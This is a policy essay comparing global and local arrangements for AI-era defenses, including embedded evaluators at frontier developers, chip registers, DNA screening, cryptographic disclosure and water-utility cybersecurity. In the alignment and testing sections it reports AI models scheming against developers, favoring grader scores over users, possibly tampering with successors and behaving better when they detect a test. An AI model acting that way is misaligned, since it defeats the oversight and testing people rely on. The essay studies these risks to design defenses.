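Testing a model that might help design a pathogen differs from running a town's pumps in more ways than how far a failure would spread. Five questions help to decide how widely people should organize a defensive function:

1. How far do its effects spill over?
2. How do contributions combine? Everyone's protection may depend on the weakest effort, the best one or the total.
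3. Which parts of the work cost less per unit when a larger organization does them?
4. Who has the necessary knowledge, and can they share it?
5. How could whoever controls the function abuse that control?

The first question shows whether one country can do the work alone. If it can't, the other four help to decide how countries should cooperate. A global arrangement could be one body with its own staff and powers, many bodies applying a common standard, or a few independent bodies exchanging results. All the functions in the table have effects that can reach every country, so the table compares them only on the other four questions. The last column gives the form of cooperation that seems to fit each function best.

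| Function | How contributions combine | Where scale saves most | Who has the knowledge | Likely abuse | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Best shot to find a method, weakest link to use it | Experiments on very large models | Frontier developers and a few research groups | Keeping a safety method from rivals | Several linked teams |
| Testing frontier models | Mostly best shot, since one team's discovery can warn everyone | Expert staff and secure access | Developers and the evaluators they admit | Hiding bad results | Common standards and several evaluators |
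| Verifying training runs | Weakest link | One register of chips | Chipmakers and data center operators | Stealing secrets or cutting off rivals | One body with a narrow task |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest link | One list of dangerous sequences | DNA suppliers and biologists | Spying on customers' research | A common standard |
| Custody of cryptographic weaknesses | Best shot to find them, weakest link to keep them secret | Expert review | AI companies and the officials they inform | Reading other people's messages | A few linked custodians |

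### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to find out why a model pursues aims that nobody intended. They then change its training and check whether the change worked or only taught the model to hide the problem. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, has done such work with OpenAI, a frontier developer. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes several of their joint projects. In one, the researchers stress-tested training meant to stop models from scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. In another, they found that as training by trial and error continues, models can increasingly favor whatever earns a good score from the grader over what users ask for.

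Most of this work takes place at frontier developers or with their permission, because outsiders can't see how the models were trained. Developers sometimes help each other. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in summer 2025 to look for problems their own tests might have missed.

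Experiments on the largest models are expensive, and a method that works could help every developer, so governments have good reason to share the cost. They could jointly fund several teams to try different approaches. A single world laboratory would be risky, because nobody knows which line of research will succeed and one director's wrong guess could hold back the whole field.

A developer that pays for research into what happens inside AI models has little reason to give competitors the parts that also make models more useful. Goodfire, a company that does this research, will work at OpenAI mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Without having to run any laboratories, an international fund could make publication a condition of its grants or pay a developer to release a method that others need.

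### Testing frontier models

Until recently, outside testers often received a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A misaligned model might already have done harm inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on things testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

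In the fall of 2026, two developers began letting evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or has commercial value. Evaluators can examine that information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

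OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Six people with company equipment and internal tools |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
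| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits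 the company for starting the program voluntarily but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

Redactions can matter a great deal even when the evaluator is free to state its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, but much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust that METR chose well among them. Scientists normally address such doubts by publishing their data for others to check. When the data can't be published, the closest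 substitute is a second evaluator with the same access and no stake in agreeing with the first.

Few people have the skills to evaluate AI systems, and a developer can't safely open its systems to fifty national teams. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how, in one pilot exercise, a single evaluator examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All governments could use the results of such work. But if METR became the main evaluator everywhere, they would all share any blind spot in its methods, which is a reason to have several evaluators, though not one in every country.

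Developers also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, which would remove one conflict of interest but not this larger one. A public body that accredited evaluators and assigned them to developers would do more, without having to do any testing itself.

Some common standards are beginning to take shape. On November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," which leaves them room to refuse. *AI firms sign Macron's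 Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. Neither Google nor Meta signed, so even strict terms would not have covered two of the companies that METR examined in the spring.

### Verifying large training runs

If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would want to know that the others were keeping their promises. The hardware is much harder to hide than the software. A treaty might, for example, cover any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so a developer that wanted the model in 90 days would need about 32,000 such chips. They would fill a large data center and use tens of megawatts of electricity.

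Researchers have proposed ways to check how advanced chips are used. Inspectors would start with a register listing each chip as it left the factory. Each chip would periodically record a kind of fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would then compare the records from a random sample of chips with the training their owners had declared.

A small sample could be enough. If a developer used 32,000 of a million registered chips for a secret run, a random check of 100 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those 32,000. Keeping the register complete is harder, because inspectors will never draw a chip that isn't on it. The concentration of the industry makes this easier, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips themselves. A register could therefore begin at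 a small number of factories.

No international body does this as of late 2026. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But export controls don't affect what buyers do with the chips, and the European rule depends on developers to report their own training.

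This function has the best case for a single global body. One country that sheltered secret training runs could make everyone else's restraint pointless, and rival governments won't accept each other's word. The body could still be limited to keeping the register, drawing the sample and reporting whether the records matched, while the power to order a shutdown stayed elsewhere. National or regional inspectors could make many of the visits. Argentina and Brazil have run a joint agency since 1991 that inspects nuclear facilities in both countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects them and reaches its own conclusions.

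Inspectors with access to every large data center would see valuable secrets, and a government that controlled the register could use it to deny chips to its rivals. Verification also has technical limits. A fixed computing threshold will miss more models as developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computing power, and anyone who steals a finished model can use it without a large training run.

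### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories order much of their DNA from suppliers, which make the requested sequence and ship it. To keep people from obtaining parts of a dangerous virus this way, careful suppliers use software to compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and a biologist reviews uncertain matches. They also check that the customer is a genuine researcher.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, screen orders under a shared protocol. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, offers suppliers free screening software and works on common standards. Governments have been less consistent. In 2024, the United States adopted a policy that tied federal research money to the use of suppliers that screen, then ordered a revision in May 2025.

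A customer refused by one supplier can try another, so screening is a weakest-link good. In a 2023 test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Unlike the regions in the network example, a supplier can gain by free-riding. It would bear almost none of the harm from a pathogen, but it pays the full cost of screening and loses the sales it turns down.

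AI makes screening against a list of known dangers less reliable. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on an update. The team left the most sensitive data with IBBIS, which decides who may see it. Small suppliers that could not have found this weakness by themselves could install the improved software.

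A single office that screened the world's DNA orders would know what every drug company was working on. A common standard avoids this by letting suppliers check orders on their own premises against a shared, encrypted list. A central body would then update the list and send suppliers test orders to check their screening. Governments can enforce the standard through buyers, as the American policy did, by requiring laboratories they fund to use only suppliers that pass. A foreign supplier would then have to screen orders to keep those customers, even if its own government didn't require it. The standard would also have to cover the makers of benchtop machines, which let laboratories print DNA without ordering it.

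### Custody of cryptographic weaknesses

Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who finds a shortcut could read messages or forge signatures wherever people use the same method. Anyone who knows of a shortcut must decide whom to tell and when.

Publication is the obvious choice when the stakes are low. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in production, so other cryptographers could study them without endangering the public.

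The next findings were more serious. On December 2, the American government announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

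The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that these restrictions leave knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails with two companies and the officials they consult. The joint statement mentions no other government, though banks and hospitals everywhere use the same mathematics.

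The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, argues against slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to prepare, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. But the December findings support her second point, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, others may well be close behind.

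Her argument leaves open who should know in the meantime. Secrecy is a weakest-link good, because one leak is enough to end it, and this favors a small group. If each organization that holds a secret has a 2 percent chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak is about 4 percent with two holders and about 18 percent with ten.

A group can also be too small. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American government systems and intercepts foreign communications, so it could use a weakness that it ought to help fix. The agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Someone else obtained the tool and published it in 2017, and hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

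A small group may also lack the experts to judge a finding. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtle speedup like the AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem means what its authors think it means. Many of those experts work at universities outside the United States.

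A few custodians in different countries, chosen before the next discovery, could share this job. Each would include cryptographers who don't work for an intelligence agency or an AI company. A finding would become public on a fixed date unless most of the custodians agreed to a delay, so no single custodian could keep a weakness for its own use. They would also need to agree on what to tell the public. In its own notice on December 2, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while in a joint statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

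### One institution or a network

Several governments would like an international body to take on some of these functions. On September 21, 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative of Finland and Norway. They asked companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

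*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, climate and arms agreements and finds two clear advantages in a central body, which are that it has more power and costs its members less. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties had no such center, and for decades the agreement to protect the ozone layer worked against the climate treaty by encouraging the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Separate bodies also hold so many meetings that poor countries and civil society groups can't attend them all, and each body has to hire its own AI experts.

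The main disadvantages of a central body are slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a large tariff cut in eight months, while the round of talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. The features that keep a central body stable may also prevent it from adapting. It gives lobbyists a single target, though powerful actors can capture scattered institutions too, since they can afford to send people to every meeting. Cihon and colleagues worry most about a central body that survives without being effective, because it could block a better alternative.

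Events since 2020 support the warning about speed. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States blocked it at the G7, and a looser partnership took its place in 2020. Six years later, the leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call were still asking others to explore an institution. Smaller arrangements moved much faster. Britain set up an AI safety institute in November 2023, and a network of such institutes held its first meeting a year later. Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026, and METR's team was at work by mid-October.

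Brittleness is harder to check because no central AI body has existed long enough to test. The European Union's AI Act hints at the problem. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared the following year, negotiators had to work out new rules for general-purpose models before the law could take effect in 2024. A global institution designed in 2020 would probably not have planned for evaluators inside companies or for AI that finds weaknesses in cryptography. Cihon and colleagues suggest protections including regular renegotiation, rules that expire unless members renew them, and a structure that lets members add new tasks one at a time.

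International agreements can have many members or strict rules, but rarely both. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The Paris Declaration on AI did worse, since its terms are soft and the American and Chinese governments still have not signed it.

A fragmented system also lets powerful actors choose the forum that suits them, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. In a small example noted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its evaluator program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but did not mention Altman's more demanding promise. Forum shopping can also help, as when campaigners against landmines left a stalled forum and won a ban in another.

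In 2020, Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring whether scattered bodies contradicted each other, worked together and filled the gaps between them, rather than recommending a central body. By the end of 2026, there was some coordination. The Paris Declaration openly built on earlier efforts, including the Finnish and Norwegian call and the network of evaluation institutes. But two large gaps remained, since no international body verified training runs or had custody of the cryptographic findings.

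Komaitis (2026), a writer on internet governance, would rather expand the network. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, he says the first part of the Finnish and Norwegian call, on testing and standards, is essential, but that the proposed institution deserves more thought. He argues that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies, and that governments should fix this by building their own expertise from the bottom up.

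Komaitis's model is the internet, which no single organization runs. One body writes technical standards, regional registries distribute network addresses, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates critical identifiers. Internet security is similarly decentralized. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, experts set up a response center, but it did not become a world authority. Other networks and countries formed their own teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST helped them exchange information. For AI, Komaitis wants evaluation institutes in many countries, with common methods, accreditation and controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

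This is a good plan for testing, and it fits DNA screening almost as well. It also addresses the trust problem with METR's redacted evidence better than a single world evaluator would, as long as developers admit more than one institute. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. The incentives also differ, because a network operator must follow the internet's common protocols to exchange traffic with anyone else, while a developer that ignores a safety standard can keep its customers and may even gain an advantage.

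Verification of training runs therefore needs more than voluntary cooperation. Even the internet needs a consistent central record of addresses, because two websites can't share the same one. A register of chips has a similar need. The institution that Finland and Norway want to explore could start with only that register, under a mandate that expires after ten years unless its members renew it. More than 30 countries had joined the call by mid-October, according to Komaitis. But the launch list included neither the United States nor China, where most frontier developers are based, and a register that left out their data centers would miss most of the chips it was meant to count.

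## Defensive functions better left local

Even a complete register of chips would not protect a water plant from a flaw in its pump controls. An AI model in a distant data center may start the work of defending the plant, but someone has to finish it on site. The case for working at a large scale changes between those steps.

### From the flaw to the pump

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the software of a programmable logic controller (PLC). *Water systems on alert* (Marshall Independent, 2026) explains that these industrial computers turn a pump on when a water tower runs low and off when it is full, so nobody has to watch the equipment around the clock. Thousands of utilities might use the same controller. The table follows the flaw to one of those utilities.

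| Step | What a larger organization does better | What depends on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searching the software once for every user | Knowing which equipment the town owns |
| Writing the patch | Fixing and testing the product once | Whether the controller is too old to get a patch |
| Deciding when to install it | Judging how soon attackers will use the flaw | When the pumps can safely stop |
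| Keeping water running | Lending generators and crews | Which valves to turn by hand, and how long the tower will last |
| Recovering from an attack | Supplying forensic experts | A correct copy of the plant's own program |

The first two steps are clearly better done at scale. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments defend their computers, says that most of the flaws affecting them are in products they buy or in open-source software. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reports Rose's figures, which show that disclosures of new flaws rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026. Rose attributes the increase to more people and better AI tools looking for flaws, and estimates that about 90 percent are not practically exploitable. That would still leave about 1,700 from October 2026 alone.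 A national service can rank these by danger for everyone, but a town needs a list of its own equipment to know which ones matter to it. Its staff then have to test and install a patch for each of those.

The utility should have most of the say over when to install a patch, because installation carries its own risk. Suppose a tower can supply 60,000 gallons before cutting into its firefighting reserve. The town uses 5,000 gallons an hour at night and 20,000 in the morning, so it can go without its pumps for twelve hours at the nighttime rate but only three at the morning rate. If a failed installation takes four hours to reverse, the technician should start around midnight. A distant agency wouldn't know these numbers, or that the local cannery starts work at five.

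Even expert organizations can break their own systems. In mid-November 2026, a wave of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and others. Quinlan reports that problems in IT administration, not cyberattacks, caused them, and that many state and local governments lost their email when Microsoft's services failed. The National Security Agency had an outage in the same period, which the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). An order to patch every pump in the country immediately could cause similar outages at hundreds of water plants.

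Waiting to update is dangerous too, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. A national agency sees attacks in many places, so it can judge that danger better than a town can. It could set a deadline, perhaps three days for the worst flaws, and let each utility choose when to update within it. A utility that couldn't meet the deadline could disconnect the controller and run the pump by hand until a technician arrived.

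### The attacks of summer 2026

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Associated Press's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reports attacks on nine systems in Michigan, all of which kept operating safely. Officials suspected Iranian hackers, but the government had not publicly named a culprit in the weeks after the attacks.

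The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the method in a joint alert on July 30. By then, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. According to the agencies' *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached controllers that were directly exposed to the internet. They changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control some of their equipment. Outside contractors had given several victims similar network setups, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack at many sites.

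The alert does not mention AI, and attackers hardly need it to find a controller that anyone can reach. But in August, NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were already using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States, including some in water treatment. *As AI spreads, Midwest's summer cyberattacks may be just the beginning* (Shea, 2026) describes AI as strengthening attacks on Midwestern communities that are short of money.

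The national warning system had worked fairly well. Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reports that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had warned on April 7 about attacks on internet-facing controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The FBI later identified two Rockwell models as the targets of the July campaign. Utilities therefore had more than three months' notice about the right manufacturer and weakness, but many still had no one to take the controllers off the public internet.

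### Running by hand

The attack on Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, shut down the city's well and treatment plant. Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026) reports that the city could supply only the water already in its tower and asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running while its communications were down, with no effect on water levels or quality.

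An alert operator had noticed the trouble in Braham, and the system was running again after about an hour and a half. The city then disconnected the plant from the internet. Its two public works employees had to be inside the plant to change anything, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). If the plant needed constant attention, each of them would have to work 84 hours a week. Manual operation can get a small town through an emergency, but staffing a plant that way for years is expensive.

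Other places fared worse, and the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Some communities told residents to boil their water, although officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The damage depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual control. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reports that most affected utilities kept operating this way, though it names only a few of them.

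A state agency can write a model emergency plan and run drills for many utilities, but it can't know that one valve sticks in winter or that the only person who remembers how to start the old pump is about to retire. Staff also lose the ability to run equipment by hand if they don't practice, so someone at each site has to keep practicing when nothing is wrong.

Hospitals also need to be able to work without computers. In May 2024, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, hit Ascension, a chain of about 140 American hospitals. Staff went back to paper records, some hospitals diverted ambulances, and restoring electronic records across the chain took about five weeks. A chain can design and print paper forms for all its hospitals, but the nurses on each ward have to know how to order a blood test without a computer and who will carry the sample to the laboratory.

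Hospitals also depend more on their neighbors than most water plants do. After ransomware hit the Scripps hospitals in San Diego in 2021, Christian Dameff and colleagues found that nearby emergency departments had more patients and longer waits. Each hospital should plan how it will work on paper when its computers are down, but a regional body needs to decide where the ambulances go.

Preparation also affects how far an attack spreads and how long recovery takes. Topping's *Ransomware forces Lancaster, Ohio, to take city computers offline* (2026) describes an August 6 attack that delayed card payments and other computer work in Lancaster but did not directly affect water or 911 service. Recovery was still incomplete on August 28. In Suisun City, California, an attack disrupted 911 dispatch along with finance, planning and public works. IANS Research's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Local Governments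 Across Four States* (2026) suggests that these services shared too much infrastructure or depended too heavily on each other. A town can reduce this risk in advance by keeping 911 dispatch and water pumps on separate systems from payroll.

Recovery is expensive even for cities that refuse to pay a ransom. ITIF's *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that attackers demanded $76,000 from Baltimore and $55,000 from Atlanta. Baltimore spent $10 million to $18 million on recovery, and Atlanta spent about $17 million. Few small towns could employ the necessary specialists year-round, so sharing them makes sense. But at least one victim of the water attacks found changes to the programs on its controllers, and an outside expert can't spot such a change without knowing what the program was supposed to do.

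### Help without control

One objection to leaving this work local is that small governments lack the staff and money for it. In a 2024 survey, 80 percent of local respondents had fewer than five employees dedicated to security. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, also reports that 35 percent of local governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 46 percent of state governments. Most states therefore missed the benchmark too, which is a reason for caution about moving the work upward.

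A larger authority can fulfill its duty to help without taking over. The United States has tried this through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the Center for Internet Security runs. For more than 20 years, federal money let state and local governments join for free. MS-ISAC served 19,000 organizations and communities, according to *Warner Will Introduce Bill to Fund Critical Cyber Information Sharing Program* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

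The MS-ISAC collected reports of attacks and passed warnings to its members. It also ran a 24-hour security operations center, blocked connections to known malicious websites, and helped members investigate and recover from attacks. It did not run its members' computers or decide when they should install patches. The village police in Phoenix, Illinois, had a similar arrangement with the county's laboratory.

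The Department of Homeland Security ended the funding on September 30, 2025. According to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*, the official reasons were overlap with other federal programs and changed priorities. CISA said it would support local governments through grants, free tools and direct assistance, but a CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was offering "nothing new" in the near future to replace the free services.

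Members now have to pay, and the lowest fee has risen to $1,495 a year, for organizations with budgets under $25 million. The fee covers threat intelligence, website blocking, the operations center and help with incidents, and members can buy extra services such as network monitoring. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*, from the Center for Internet Security, cites a 2025 study that put the market value of the combined services at more than $200,000 for some organizations.

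Even so, most members left. By mid-June 2026, 21 states, two territories and roughly 2,700 local jurisdictions belonged to MS-ISAC, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Some cities and counties couldn't afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year. Others may have doubted that they would use close to $200,000 worth of services. A website filter needs little attention from the town, but a report on a new threat is of little use if nobody in the office has time to read it.

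A town's coverage came to depend on its state. Texas bought a membership for more than 6,000 organizations through November 2026. In February, Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) listed Minnesota among eight states that had paid only for state agencies, so a town like Braham would have had to join on its own. Membership might not have stopped the July attacks, because blocking a town's computers from contacting malicious websites does not prevent an outsider from connecting to an exposed pump controller.

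The departures could also weaken the warnings, because fewer members report what they see. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center for Internet Security judges the effect minimal overall and in some ways positive. The Center sells the memberships, so an outside assessment would be more convincing.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 8, 2026, to restore the funding. The bill went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It would provide $50 million for fiscal year 2027 and each year after, MeriTalk reports. Spread across 19,000 organizations, that is about $2,600 each per year. At the low estimate, Baltimore's recovery cost as much as the entire program would in ten weeks.

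In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot program with OpenAI that addresses the shortage of labor more directly. Participating governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm flaws in their systems, decide which are most urgent and help fix them. The announcement described the program's aims but gave no results. If the pilot works, one technician might do work that once took several, but governments would depend more on a few AI suppliers.

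A tool that only finds flaws would give the technician more to fix. In May, Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026) reported that some state and local bodies were not rushing to get advanced cyber models because they lacked the capacity to use them. The pilot should therefore count not only how many flaws the AI finds, but also how many towns fix and how often the repairs cause outages.

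The MS-ISAC's history is good evidence that a national body can help thousands of governments without commanding them. The evidence that this help made people safer is much weaker, because the number of members and the value of the services don't measure how many attacks succeeded. Coverage has been uneven since 2025, so researchers could test the effect by comparing towns in states that bought membership for everyone with similar towns elsewhere. They would need to control for other kinds of preparedness, which may also be higher in states willing to pay.

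The same history shows that such help can be fragile when it depends on one source of money. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), the department also restricted the use of federal grants for the program. This made one source of help harder for towns to afford, even though the department had no authority over how they ran their pumps. States reduce this risk when they pay for their own towns' help. Towns can also pool their money, for example by having several small utilities share a security technician.

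Some state control may still be justified, because a town that ignores repeated warnings can leave its residents without water, and its unsecured equipment may help an attacker reach others. A state could require every utility to take its controllers off the public internet, check compliance by scanning from outside, and pay for the work where the town can't. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that experts asked for both money and stronger security controls after the July attacks. Such a narrow rule would set a minimum while leaving the operator's job local.

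### Deliberation against mass persuasion

Defense against mass persuasion also involves tasks at different scales. During the November outages, Rose's colleagues tracked false stories about a "global blackout" on November 17, some of which foreign adversaries amplified. A platform or a national team can see thousands of accounts spreading the same story, while a town may see only a few posts. But residents who want to know whether their power will stay on can ask someone at the local utility, perhaps someone they have met.

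People can also prepare together for harder questions. In *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) recommend citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected, broadly representative group takes time to learn about an issue and look for common ground. They think local assemblies benefit from knowledge of the community and from the trust that comes when people can see and influence decisions directly. A global assembly would have no public authority to carry out its recommendations. They point to a global assembly on climate whose declaration included seven broad, one-sentence statements and had little concrete effect.

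Verhulst and Chwalisz write about how communities should govern AI, which is a different goal from resisting propaganda, but some features of an assembly should help with both. Someone with a few AI agents could flood an online consultation with thousands of invented residents, but could not easily pass them off as neighbors at an assembly that meets in person. Members also hear replies to a persuasive claim before they decide what to think of it.

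Oregon has tried something similar at the state level. Starting in 2010, it brought together panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters, who spent several days questioning the campaigns for and against a ballot measure. The state then printed each panel's findings in the pamphlet it mailed to voters. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and their colleagues found that reading the findings improved voters' knowledge of the measures. This is encouraging, but the research did not test whether better-informed voters could resist an AI system built to persuade them.

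Assemblies are too slow to answer a rumor on the morning of an election, and they involve few people directly. Whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers can also steer an assembly. A national office could reasonably share methods and train moderators, but if it supplied the same briefing to every town, it could mislead them all if it were biased or compromised.

### Making local defense easier

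New technology could make more functions suitable for local control. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, restates his case for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not require giving more power to a central authority. He argues that these aims support each other because decentralized and democratic societies do best when defense is easy, while easy attack tends to lead to a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

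Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, pocket devices detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends after about 60 percent of people follow advice to wear a mask when their device detects the virus and to stay home if they test positive.

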